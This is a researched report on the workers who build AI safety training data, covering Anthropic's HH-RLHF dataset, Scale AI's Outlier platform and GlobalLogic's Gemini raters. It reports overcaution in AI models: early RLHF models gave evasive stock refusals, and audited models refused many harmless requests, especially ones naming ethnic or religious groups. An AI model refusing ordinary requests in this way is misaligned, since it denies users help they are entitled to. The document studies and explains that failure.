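Early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. Bai and colleagues report that some recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, while others answered difficult questions with little more than "I can't answer that."

The flatmate example shows how this can happen. Suppose one answer explains how to get past the lock screen and the other is "I can't answer that." The worker correctly marks the first as more harmful, so the evasive answer wins. Now suppose the choice is between "I can't answer that" and a reply that declines, explains why spying on a flatmate is wrong and offers help with the quarrel. Neither is harmful, so the question gives the worker no reason to favour the better one. Anthropic also discarded comparisons in which workers expressed only the weakest preference, which probably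 removed many such pairs. The reward model was therefore trained on many examples in which evasion won and few in which it lost to a better answer.

Red-team conversations always continued from the more harmful answer, so the later turns began with an assistant that had already gone along with the request. Bai and colleagues say that beyond the first turn their models never saw what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. They wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", one that explains its objection and perhaps talks the person out of the plan, but the data showed it only what to avoid.

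Evasion is also easy to learn, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request and produce a stock sentence, whereas a helpful answer requires knowledge of the subject. In training, harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the workers' data, while helpfulness scores still had room to improve.

None of this was label noise in the usual sense, because the workers answered the question they were asked. More careful or better-paid workers would probably have given much the same answers. Anthropic also had practical reasons for the question. In an early version, workers tried to provoke harm while choosing the *less* harmful answer, and some got confused and made mistakes. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using a larger share of ordinary requests for help in RLHF, and recommended that future projects ask workers for the best possible answer.

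Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem eight months later in *Constitutional AI*. They concluded that the workers had rewarded evasiveness, probably because of how the task was worded. For new tests of the models, they told workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two similarly harmless answers. Under this rule, the older kind of RLHF model scored worse in the later stages of its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. Its lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful was also much smaller than in the earlier paper. These results fit the explanation, but the wording may not account for the whole change, because Anthropic had also switched to workers from another vendor, Surge AI. The paper mainly proposed having a model judge harmlessness by written principles, though it still used the red team's prompts.

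### Audits of the released dataset

Anthropic released the comparisons in a public dataset now called HH-RLHF, for "helpful and harmless". According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), other researchers have used it to train more than 200 models, so the workers' choices affected many models outside Anthropic. Chehbouni and colleagues read a random tenth of the harmlessness data, about 4,200 conversations, and classified the answers that workers had preferred as less harmful.

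Only 11.8% of the chosen responses were acceptable, in that the model refused for a good reason or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, for instance by repeating the question, misunderstanding it or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse.

Workers often had to choose between two harmful answers, so 43.7% is not the rate at which they chose wrongly. A reward model can still learn something from such a pair, because its training requires only a judgment of which answer is worse. The danger is greater if a developer treats the preferred answers as good ones and uses them in supervised fine-tuning. The sorting is also limited, because the researchers did it themselves and only one of them read each conversation.

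The lack of a definition of harm also affected the requests. Some workers asked about violent crime or bestiality, others asked about farts or what they might write in alphabet soup, and one asked whether time only flows forward. The dataset has no label for severity, so all of these count equally in training.

Chehbouni and colleagues then chose three small, older models because they had no extensive safety training that could confuse the results. They trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. To measure refusals, they used XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

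| Model | Harmful requests refused, after helpful data only | Harmful requests refused, after full dataset | Harmless requests refused, after helpful data only | Harmless requests refused, after full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% | 61.2% | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% | 44.2% | 0.1% | 16.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% | 62.5% | 0.1% | 26.0% |

The harmlessness data clearly taught these models to refuse too much. GPT-2 turned down a third of the harmless requests. However, the count of refusals relies on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so it includes answers like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part alone. Some of this apparent caution is probably imitation of the failed answers that workers had preferred.

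Over-refusal varied by subject. In a second test, the researchers took 50 requests about discrimination and swapped in 50 different words for groups of people. GPT-2 refused 92% of the harmless requests that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpful data. A model can therefore learn to associate the name of a group with harm. Template attacks may have strengthened this association, since a template for insults can name a new group each time, but nobody has measured how much.

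To test the explanation, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of the 50 words and trained the models again. On XSTest, GPT-2's refusals of harmless requests fell from 34% to 23% and OPT's from 26% to 21%, while Pythia's rose by one percentage point. All three models also refused fewer harmful requests, so part of the improvement may come from refusing less overall. The association with group names is probably one cause of over-refusal, but not the only one.

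These models were small and trained with a method that Anthropic did not use, so the percentages are weak evidence about any commercial chatbot. But Bai and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their much larger models. Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the dataset. Half of them described the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a consequence of making models safe, but much of it may instead come from asking workers a narrow question and giving them poor answers to choose from.

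Other audits looked for plain errors in the combined helpful and harmless data. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version that leaves out 3,604 of about 76,000 training comparisons, or nearly 5%. In 548 of these the two answers were repetitive, such as identical answers, and in 54 one answer was empty. Another 2,368 were too close to call. A basic automatic check would have caught the empty and identical answers, but even a careful worker may have had to guess when a pair was too close to call.

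Wrong choices are much harder to count. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) covers the 8,552 comparisons that researchers set aside for testing models. An automatic method flagged 450 as suspicious, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, judged 191 of the labels wrong. When models from two other companies judged the same comparisons, at least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

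*RLTHF* (2025) reports a far higher figure. A reward model trained on all the human labels disagreed with 25% of them, and reversing those labels improved the overall performance of models trained on the data. This suggests that the reversals corrected more errors than they introduced, but not that a quarter of the labels were wrong. The paper attributes errors in such datasets to the "heavy workload on human labelers" without measuring anyone's workload. Anthropic's public records of the attacks can't show whether workload caused errors, because they list each worker's number and platform but not the time spent on a conversation.

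## Scale AI's Outlier platform: writing harmful prompts and safe answers

Freelancers on Outlier, a platform that the San Francisco data vendor Scale AI started in 2023, have written both harmful requests and the answers a model should give. Anthropic's 2022 red team wrote only the requests. More than 900,000 people produce training data on Outlier for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. Meta also owns 49% of Scale. Much of the work covers subjects such as mathematics, languages and coding, and it is unclear how many of these people write safety-training examples.

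### The Air Galoshes guide

In 2025 Business Insider obtained some of Outlier's instructions for its workers, including a 46-page document called "Air Galoshes Safety SFT". Outlier gives its projects code names that hide the client, and AlgorithmWatch found others called Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, so the workers were writing answers for a model to imitate.

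Outlier organised the harmful requests by risk category. Workers who later sued Scale list suicide, self-harm, hate, violent crime, sexual crime and non-violent crime, though they may have worked on other projects. Categories let a developer count its examples in each one and order more where it has few. Anthropic's red team, which chose its own subjects, had left gaps such as malicious code.

Workers also had to write harmful and benign requests in pairs. In an invented example from the non-violent crime category, a worker might pair a request for a fake payslip to show a landlord with a question about how a landlord can check that a payslip is genuine. Anthropic's 2022 data had no such pairs.

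The guide included a safety rubric, a set of criteria for judging whether an answer is safe, and a rule against relying on personal judgement. One worker might think a fake payslip excusable in a city where landlords demand absurdly high incomes, while another might find any question about payslip fraud suspicious. If both follow the rubric, they should write much the same answers, which makes the training examples consistent. This is a sensible response to the disagreements that affected both OpenAI's and Anthropic's labels. But it may also require a worker to write what she believes is a bad answer to a suicidal person.

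Outlier also asked for variety, which the template attacks in Anthropic's data had lacked, but its bonuses may have discouraged it. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for the Paris research collective DiPLab, told Reuters that the platform had offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. A worker who slept for eight of those hours would have less than five minutes per task. Le Bonniec's figures come from interviews and concern Outlier in general, so safety projects may not have offered such bonuses. If they did, the bonuses would have rewarded workers for using the templates that the guide was meant to prevent.

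Only one subject was off limits for prompts. It was presumably child sexual abuse, since a Scale spokesman said the company does not take on projects that may include such material, according to Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*. Sama's labellers had to read other people's descriptions of abuse, whereas Outlier workers had to think up and write harmful requests themselves.

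The 46-page guide is good evidence of the work Outlier asked for, but weaker evidence of the work it received. It doesn't show how many workers read the whole guide or whether Outlier paid them for reading it.

### From $55 an hour to less than $5

One Outlier worker reported earning $55 an hour, more than most of the people in the earlier cases could have made and good pay for a student or freelancer almost anywhere.

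Other Outlier workers give very different accounts of their pay. John, who lived in Brighton and was about to begin a doctorate in literature, told AlgorithmWatch that he started at $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his effective rate to $11.25. Counting all their unpaid time, a language worker in Portugal estimated that they earned around $4 an hour, a worker in the United States less than $5, and one in Germany $7.

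Unpaid training explains only part of this gap. If the worker on $55 had also spent a quarter of the time on unpaid training, the real rate would still have been about $41. The larger part comes from the rates themselves, which vary with country, language and qualifications. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) reports that Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, found Outlier advertising up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. None of these advertisements was specifically for safety work.

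Advertised rates are not very reliable. In 2024 Outlier's recruiters offered the New York journalist Emilie Friedlander $21 an hour, then $40, then $25 within a few weeks, according to Inc.'s *'It's a Scam.' Accusations of Mass Non-Payment Grow Against Scale AI's Subsidiary*. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a mathematics student who joined for an advertised rate of $50, but half of his tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. He earned nothing for a problem that the model solved too easily, even if he had spent an hour looking for a hard one. A red-team project could create a similar incentive if it paid only for prompts that succeeded, but there is no evidence that Air Galoshes worked this way.

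Time caps made earnings even less predictable. A teacher with a doctorate told AlgorithmWatch that they had spent two hours reworking a document. The system flagged two faults, but the teacher could find only one before the timer ran out, and earned nothing for the task. Workers could pause the timer to go to the toilet, but the break was unpaid. Another worker, in India, earned $20 to $30 comparing answers, but Outlier suspended the account for an unspecified breach of policy and paid none of the money.

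Scale says it pays at least the minimum wage in the countries where it operates. It also says workers know the rate before they accept a task, according to Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Workers can still misjudge their earnings, because the rate applies only to the minutes that Outlier counts. The minimum-wage claim is harder to accept, because AlgorithmWatch found British job advertisements that offered less than the legal minimum of £12.21 an hour, with even lower rates possible for training and overtime.

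Some of Scale's clients set their own minimum pay. Anthropic, which AlgorithmWatch lists among those clients, requires that data labellers be paid at least $16 an hour, according to Rojas's report for the news agency AFP, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*. Such a minimum would help someone in John's position only if it also covered the hours spent on training.

### Leaving a project and declining a category

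Scale says that workers may leave a project at any time. Workers say that they could not decline a category within one.

Both can be right. A worker who lost a brother to suicide, for example, might have no trouble writing about fraud or hate speech. If one project covers all three, she must either write about suicide or give up the fraud and hate speech work too. The right Scale described to AFP is somewhat broader. The company said that it always warns workers about sensitive subjects in advance and that they can stop a task at any time. That would let her avoid one prompt about suicide, but the next task could be about suicide too.

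Workers who abandon a task on Outlier may also lose the pay for it, and those who leave a project may have no other work to go to. AlgorithmWatch's interviewees dreaded the "Empty Queue", the message that no work is available. One got emails about new tasks at around one in the morning and woke to find the tasks gone, while others stayed up all night to catch them. So workers might well stay on projects they would rather leave.

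One practical reason to limit workers' choice of categories is that if everybody skipped the most upsetting ones, the model would get few examples of the requests that matter most. But a vendor could recruit volunteers for those categories separately and pay them more. Members of Anthropic's red team were allowed to avoid upsetting subjects and still produced plenty of attacks, although they did not have to cover set categories. Epstein Becker Green, an employer-side law firm that prepares workplace policies, advises companies to let workers opt out of disturbing content.

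Scale told AFP that it provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. Outlier also held wellness sessions for people on sensitive projects, and at least one worker valued them. That worker had no obvious reason to defend the company, so the account is good evidence that some people got help, but it does not show how many knew about the sessions or had time to attend. The sessions also came after the upsetting work, whereas the right to decline a category would have spared workers some of it. Researchers who study people in these jobs have since looked at what warnings and consent can achieve.

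### Schuster: a claim for psychological harm

On 17 January 2025, six Outlier workers sued Scale and two related businesses in a federal court in California (Schuster v. Scale AI). The plaintiffs want to represent everyone who did similar work as an independent contractor, potentially thousands of people. Their claims are still allegations, and Scale disputes them.

One plaintiff, who lives in Texas, says she had to find offensive or traumatic pictures and write prompts to go with them. For the category "Sex Related Crimes", she says she found a picture of a woman with her arms tied and was instructed to ask the model how to hurt the woman. She also says she had to sort graphic prompts and images into "safe" and "unsafe". Another plaintiff says she answered messages from real people, some of whom wanted to kill themselves. Both accounts appear in *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit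 Over Allegedly ‘Constant’ Exposure*, published by ClassAction.org. Some workers describe hours-long conversations in which the model kept asking follow-up questions about a disturbing scenario.

The plaintiffs say this gave them nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder. They also say that nobody warned them about the content when they were hired, that Scale ignored people who asked for the therapist it had promised, and that it retaliated against some who complained. Scale told AFP nearly the opposite on the first two points. Records could resolve much of this dispute, since a platform that logs its tasks should be able to show whether and when a warning appeared.

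The plaintiffs allege negligence and unfair business practices. To prove negligence, they have to show that Scale owed them a duty of care, breached it, and so caused their injuries. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because depression and insomnia have many possible causes and each plaintiff's history is different.

They also allege moral injury and institutional betrayal, which fit this work unusually well. Moral injury is the damage people can suffer when they act against their deeply held values. The term seems to describe writing a request to hurt someone more naturally than reading one. Institutional betrayal is the further harm done when an organisation that people depend on fails to prevent or respond to their distress.

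Scale's spokesman, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that training models to prevent harmful content is "critical to the safe development of AI". That is a good reason to have the work done, but it doesn't address the complaint about how Scale treated the workers. Osborne also said that courts had dismissed earlier claims by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, against technology companies. Inc. cites one such case, against OpenAI and Microsoft, but it has little bearing on this one because it was about consumers' data.

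Epstein Becker Green wrote in 2025 that the court was considering the case. It is unclear whether the case has since ended, or how, and there is no known ruling on whether Scale harmed anyone.

Courts can also dismiss cases like this without considering the harm. Velez, a content moderator who worked for the outsourcing firm Telus, sued TikTok in California. Her contract with Telus required arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a lawsuit. Courthouse News reports that the judge applied that agreement to her claims against TikTok, although she had not sued Telus, and dismissed them. She could still pursue arbitration, but one person's private hearing is much less likely to change how a company runs a project than a public ruling that covers thousands of people.

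### McKinney and California's three-part test

Clarkson had already sued Scale in a California state court in December 2024 on behalf of Steve McKinney, a former Outlier worker. McKinney said Scale had promised him $25 an hour but paid him only a fraction of that. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025), he also alleged that the company abruptly removed workers from its Slack channels when they questioned their pay.

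McKinney mainly argued that Scale had misclassified its workers as independent contractors when they were legally employees. California entitles employees, but not contractors, to a minimum wage, overtime pay, meal and rest breaks, and reimbursement for expenses. If McKinney was right, Scale owed its workers wages for hours that Outlier had never counted.

California presumes that a worker is an employee. To overcome the presumption, a company has to prove all three parts of what lawyers call the ABC test:

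- A: the worker is free from the company's control and direction, both in the contract and in practice.
- B: the work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
- C: the worker has an independently established trade or business of the same kind.

Scale's case was strongest on the question of how much it controlled workers. Outlier's terms do not guarantee work or require workers to accept any, and workers use their own equipment and choose their hours. But McKinney alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its estimates and moved them to lower-paid projects without notice. A client can tell a freelance writer what it wants without becoming an employer, but a guide like Air Galoshes would also support McKinney's argument, because its 46 pages of instructions and rule against personal judgement leave workers little to decide.

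Scale's position looks much weaker on part B, because it sells the training data that its workers make. Part C would depend on the worker. A translator with her own clients might meet it when she translates, but hardly anyone runs an independent business writing harmful prompts. Scale would have to win on every part, so the flexibility it emphasises would not be enough even if a court found it genuine.

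No court decided the question. After mediation before a retired judge, Scale, its subsidiary Smart Ecosystem, the staffing firm HireArt and several executives agreed to pay $12.5 million but denied breaking the law. The agreement covers people who worked for Scale or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. These terms appear in *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, which represents employees in similar cases. The firm interprets the settlement as a sign that Scale feared the test. That is plausible, but companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

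The court gave preliminary approval and scheduled a final hearing for 30 October 2026. By 17 November the judge had not ruled, according to Infobae. Lawyers may receive up to about $4.2 million in fees, which would leave $8.3 million before other costs. Divided equally among 10,000 people, for example, that would be $830 each. Outlier's workers in Texas, Kenya or Portugal get nothing from the settlement. It covers wages and expenses, so it does not compensate anyone for psychological harm.

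Employee status would change how a worker could pursue a claim like Schuster's. In California, an employee who is injured at work normally claims on the employer's workers' compensation insurance, which pays without proof that the employer was at fault. She cannot sue for negligence unless the employer failed to insure. A worker with a diagnosed disorder might therefore do better as an employee, even though she would usually lose the right to sue. Wage law would also reduce the pay she loses by taking a break after a bad prompt, but it would not by itself let her refuse that category of prompt.

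Chloe Agape joined Scale as a contractor in November 2023, became an hourly employee the following March and a salaried one in June. She sued the company on 9 May 2025, the same day the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into whether Scale and two other companies had violated federal wage law. In her lawsuit she says that she did similar work in all three roles, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*. She also alleges that workers earned nothing for a task once its allotted time had passed. Scale called such claims inaccurate and said that feedback from its workers is "overwhelmingly positive".

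Scale's competitors face similar lawsuits. Ten days later, Clarkson sued Surge AI, alleging unpaid training and time limits that were nearly impossible to meet. In Texas, the lawsuit White v. Mercor accuses the platform of misclassifying lawyers, doctors and engineers, setting their rates and watching their screens. Mercor asked the court to send the workers to individual arbitration. The court ruled on that request on 12 November 2026 but had not published its decision by 16 November.

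### The EU Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive on platform work, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026. Unlike under California's test, a worker must first point to facts that show "direction and control" by the platform, as each country's law defines them. The law then presumes employment unless the platform proves otherwise. For contracts that already existed on 2 December, the presumption applies only from that date, but workers can still bring older claims under the previous rules. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the facts of the work, including automated monitoring, count for more than the wording of the contract.

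In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier workers on the job, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale says the complaints are unfounded. It says it uses standard tools to prevent fraud and pay people correctly, and that workers on certain projects choose to switch on a separate screen-recording tool. The complaints are about privacy law, but if noyb is right about the trackers, workers could use the same facts to argue that Scale directs and controls them.

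People disagree about how much the directive will help these workers. Leïla Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped to pass it, told AFP that it does not mention click workers, but it may still cover them. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* describes a definition of platforms that includes work done entirely online, and the rules apply to work performed in the EU wherever the company is headquartered. An Outlier worker in Lisbon could therefore fall under the directive, while a colleague doing the same task in Nairobi would not.

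Some of the directive's rules protect people whatever a court decides about their employment status. Platforms must explain their automated systems and let workers contest significant decisions before a human reviewer. Outlier's terms allow it to close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. If it suspended the account of a worker in Europe, as it did with the worker in India, that worker could at least ask a person to review the decision. The directive also forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This protects workers' privacy, but it may also prevent platforms from using automated monitoring to detect distress.

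Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers an employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). The European Commission can take late countries to court and seek fines, but the process is slow. Some governments may also use the new law to weaken existing protections. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute sees a serious risk of this in the Czech Republic, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026).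 Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy met the deadline.

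## GlobalLogic's raters for Google: shrinking time limits

The people who rate Google's AI answers at GlobalLogic, an engineering company owned by the Japanese group Hitachi, earn an hourly wage, whereas Outlier workers can lose their pay for a task that overruns. GlobalLogic's raters also complain about time, however. Those who spoke to the Guardian and WIRED in September 2025 said that the limit for a task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, then to 10, and in some accounts to 5. The history of task timers is better documented at GlobalLogic than at any other workplace of this kind, but most of the evidence comes from workers and their union because the company has said very little in public.

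### Super raters and generalists

For years, GlobalLogic had supplied Google with "generalist raters", who judge search results. In 2023 it began hiring "super raters", many of them teachers and writers with advanced degrees, to work on AI products such as the Gemini chatbot. Ricardo Levario, a former schoolteacher, was one of the first 25. He graded and rewrote the model's answers and drafted instructions for training it, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). His colleague Rachael Sawyer helped teach Google's AI to filter out hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. Safety is only part of the work, and most of what raters have said about time limits is about rating in general.

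GlobalLogic's rater workforce grew quickly and then shrank. The company eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), a summary of WIRED's findings. Raters counted about 1,800 people in early 2025, including generalists, and Fraizer put the figure at about 1,400 that May, after layoffs. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates that Google may rely on up to 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

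Pay depended on when raters were hired and by whom. Goreja reports $28 to $32 an hour for super raters whom GlobalLogic employed directly, and $18 to $22 for people who did the same work through a staffing firm. In the raters' own survey, published in the Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, super raters averaged $21.85 an hour and generalists $17.47. So by 2025 most super raters probably earned much less than the first recruits had. About 70% of those promoted had received no raise. Most raters also had no paid holidays, and by the letter's count they lost six days' pay over Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year. For a super rater earning the average wage and working eight-hour days, that comes to about $1,050.

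These are still much better wages than Sama's labellers earned. Because the raters were paid by the hour, they gained nothing by finishing sooner, and the pressure to hurry came from supervision. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the California advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a woman who checked facts for Google through the staffing firm Digitive. She described having five minutes per task and a "strict handling time, which they closely monitor".

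### What each timer leaves for judgement

Suppose a rater has to compare two 500-word answers that together contain ten factual claims worth checking. Reading both answers takes about four minutes and ten seconds at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for an adult.

| Time limit | Time left after reading | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 25 min 50 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 15 minutes | 10 min 50 s | 65 s |
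| 10 minutes | 5 min 50 s | 35 s |
| 5 minutes | 50 s | 5 s |

Looking up the safe dose of a medicine on one reliable page might take a minute. A rater with 15 minutes has just enough time to check everything. With 10 minutes she can check half, and with five she can check nothing and has to judge the answers by how they sound. These estimates are generous because they leave out the time she needs to read the user's request, compare the two answers and explain her choice.

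This calculation may overstate the time pressure, because many answers are much shorter than 500 words, practised raters work faster, and judging tone requires no research. It is unclear whether any one project went through all four time limits, or whether the shortest ones applied to simpler tasks. If GlobalLogic halved both the length of the tasks and the time allowed, raters had as much time as before for the same amount of work.

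Workers' descriptions suggest that it often did not. Vendors commonly set an "average estimated time" (AET) for each type of task. An average can be fair, since short tasks make up for long ones, but only if workers can safely exceed it on the long ones. Another Digitive worker called the AET "the almighty driver" and said that people, afraid of being the next to lose their jobs, raced to meet targets they knew were wrong.

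It is less clear who set the time limits. Google says that its suppliers determine the hours and tasks. A third Digitive worker recalled the man in charge of the Google rating projects telling staff to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project. If that is right, some of the pressure came from vendors competing for Google's business, and Google's choice of supplier could have shortened the limits even if Google never specified one.

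Time limits have also shrunk outside Google's suppliers. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes a freelancer on another platform whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

### The earlier warning about Bard

Google had heard similar complaints two years earlier. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard for the vendor Appen, wrote to Congress that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) describes documents showing deadlines as short as three minutes. A rater reading two 500-word answers at 240 words a minute would get through only 720 words in that time.

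Under the guidelines, raters had to make sure that answers contained nothing harmful, offensive or misleading. They were to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and judging helpfulness did not require "a rigorous fact check". One example concerned the dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Google replied that some of the workers worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. That is a reasonable point about some tasks, and three minutes may be enough to decide which of two short answers is more polite, but Google's reply does not explain how a rater was supposed to rule out misleading medical advice in that time.

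That September, Stackhouse (2023), in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker*, said that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to verify. Those who took too long could be locked out of paid work for days or weeks. They could hand back a task if the time limit was too short, but handing back too many could also lead to a lockout. Guessing was therefore the safest way for careful raters to protect their income. Google disputed that an AI system automatically flagged people who exceeded their time targets, and said Appen was responsible for reviewing their performance.

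On the day of Stackhouse's statement, Senator Markey's office (2023) also linked labour to quality in a letter to AI companies, warning that workers who screen out dangerous answers may have little time to assess them.

### Rating answers outside one's expertise

A rater who doesn't know a subject needs more time than one who does. Under guidelines quoted by Android Authority, GlobalLogic's raters were originally supposed to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that in December 2024 Google told GlobalLogic to stop letting raters skip prompts outside their expertise and to have them rate the parts they understood.

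There is a case for the new rule, because if everyone skips the hard prompts, Google learns least about the answers most likely to be wrong, and a layperson can still notice a confusing explanation. But a score for the parts a rater understands can easily be mistaken for a score of the whole answer. A rater who judges only the writing will prefer a clear answer that gives the wrong dose to a clumsy one that gives the right dose.

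A rater for Cynet, another of GlobalLogic's staffing firms, unintentionally showed how difficult this is. She told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had suggested ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder caused by certain psychiatric drugs, and she called the claim "completely false". But the American Academy of Neurology concluded in its 2013 guideline that ginkgo extract probably improves the condition. The model may have overstated the benefit, and she was right to worry about people treating themselves. Still, a conscientious rater who marked the whole claim as false would have trained the model on an error.

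Other instructions favoured output over checking. Workers told reporters that managers at first stressed quality but later wanted them to just get the numbers done. Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, said that managers told people who did not know something to ask Gemini, finish in five minutes and move on. This saves time but makes the rater less independent of Gemini. If Gemini's answer wrongly lists two medicines as safe together, Gemini may repeat the mistake when the rater asks about them.

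Raters were nonetheless expected to be 97% accurate. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said the training was almost non-existent and the written guidance did not cover the range of answers they saw. Fraizer adds that content moderators could no longer ask one another many questions. It is unclear from the accounts what GlobalLogic measured accuracy against. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, so a 97% target is realistic only where raters need almost no judgement to apply the guidelines, and on harder questions it encourages them to guess what the checker will think.

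### Agreement reached in a meeting

When two raters gave the same answer different scores, GlobalLogic could have them meet to agree on one. Such meetings can improve the data, because one rater may have found a source that the other missed, and OpenAI used sessions on disputed passages to clarify its instructions. But raters told the Guardian that the more forceful person often prevailed.

Suppose two raters score 100 answers, agree on 80 and meet to discuss the other 20. If one rater yields every time, the final record shows perfect agreement, with a kappa of 1, but the scores are no more accurate than if the other rater had worked alone. The record also doesn't show that 20 answers were difficult, which Google might have wanted to know. Inter-rater agreement is meaningful only if researchers measure it before the raters talk. A short time limit makes yielding more tempting, because defending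 a score takes time.

### Repeating a user's slurs

The safety rules changed in 2025. Workers told the Guardian that a model had previously not been allowed to use racial slurs at all. Under the new guidelines, it could repeat a slur that the user had written but could not introduce one. Google said that its policy on generating hate speech had not changed. Both accounts can be true if Google does not count repeating a user's slur as generating hate speech.

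The new rule has sensible uses. Someone who pastes in an abusive message and asks whether to report it should get an answer that can discuss the actual words. But someone may also paste in their own abusive post and ask the model to fix the grammar. A rule based only on who used the word first would let the model return a polished insult. Raters would need another rule about purpose to tell these requests apart.

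An answer that quotes a slur fails under the old guideline and passes under the new one. A developer that mixes ratings from before and after the change will therefore train its reward model on contradictory judgements, even if every rater followed the instructions. The new rule also takes longer to apply, because the rater has to look for the word in the user's text as well as in the model's answer.

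This work exposes raters to the material they judge. Sawyer received a waiver acknowledging that her work could harm her mental health. She did not sign it, and GlobalLogic seems to have let the matter go, but her conditions stayed the same. A Cynet contractor, however, said that signing was mandatory and that anyone who wanted to leave a task about suicide or child abuse had to ask a team leader first. In their letter, the raters said that the forms contained implicit threats to job security and that most people got no additional mental health support.

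### Whether the ratings affect Google's models

Google told Alba in 2023 that it uses a sliding scale for ratings "to improve these models", and in the next sentence that ratings "don't directly impact the output". Two years later, it similarly told the Guardian that ratings were one of many aggregated measures of how well its systems work. A hurried rating would matter much less if ratings were used only as a measure.

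The word "directly" matters because ratings could influence which model the public gets without changing any model. If Google used them only to compare two versions of Gemini, the average might still decide which one it released. Random mistakes would largely cancel out, as in Anthropic's data, but a shared habit of preferring the more confident answer, because raters have no time to check it, would not.

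Google also trains on human judgements. In its report to Stanford CRFM, Google lists human preference data among the material used in the later training of Gemini 2.5. The purpose of collecting such data is to change the model's output, so it would be odd to call the effect indirect, even though the data normally reach the language model through a reward model.

Raters' rewritten answers are even harder to reconcile with Google's reply. If Google uses these answers in supervised fine-tuning, they affect the model directly. Levario's account of his job suggests that super raters did supply corrected answers. Raters may also influence models another way, since internal documents reported by WIRED suggest that GlobalLogic was using their work to train an automatic rating system. One Digitive worker said that some tasks involved rating AI tasks. A program trained on hurried ratings could repeat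 their faults on a much larger scale.

No public record shows which GlobalLogic tasks were used for which version of Gemini, and the preference data may have come from another vendor. Google's reply is probably true of many individual ratings, but it is a poor description of the work as a whole. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the separate question of how many more mistakes raters make when they have less time.

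### A survey of 160 American data workers

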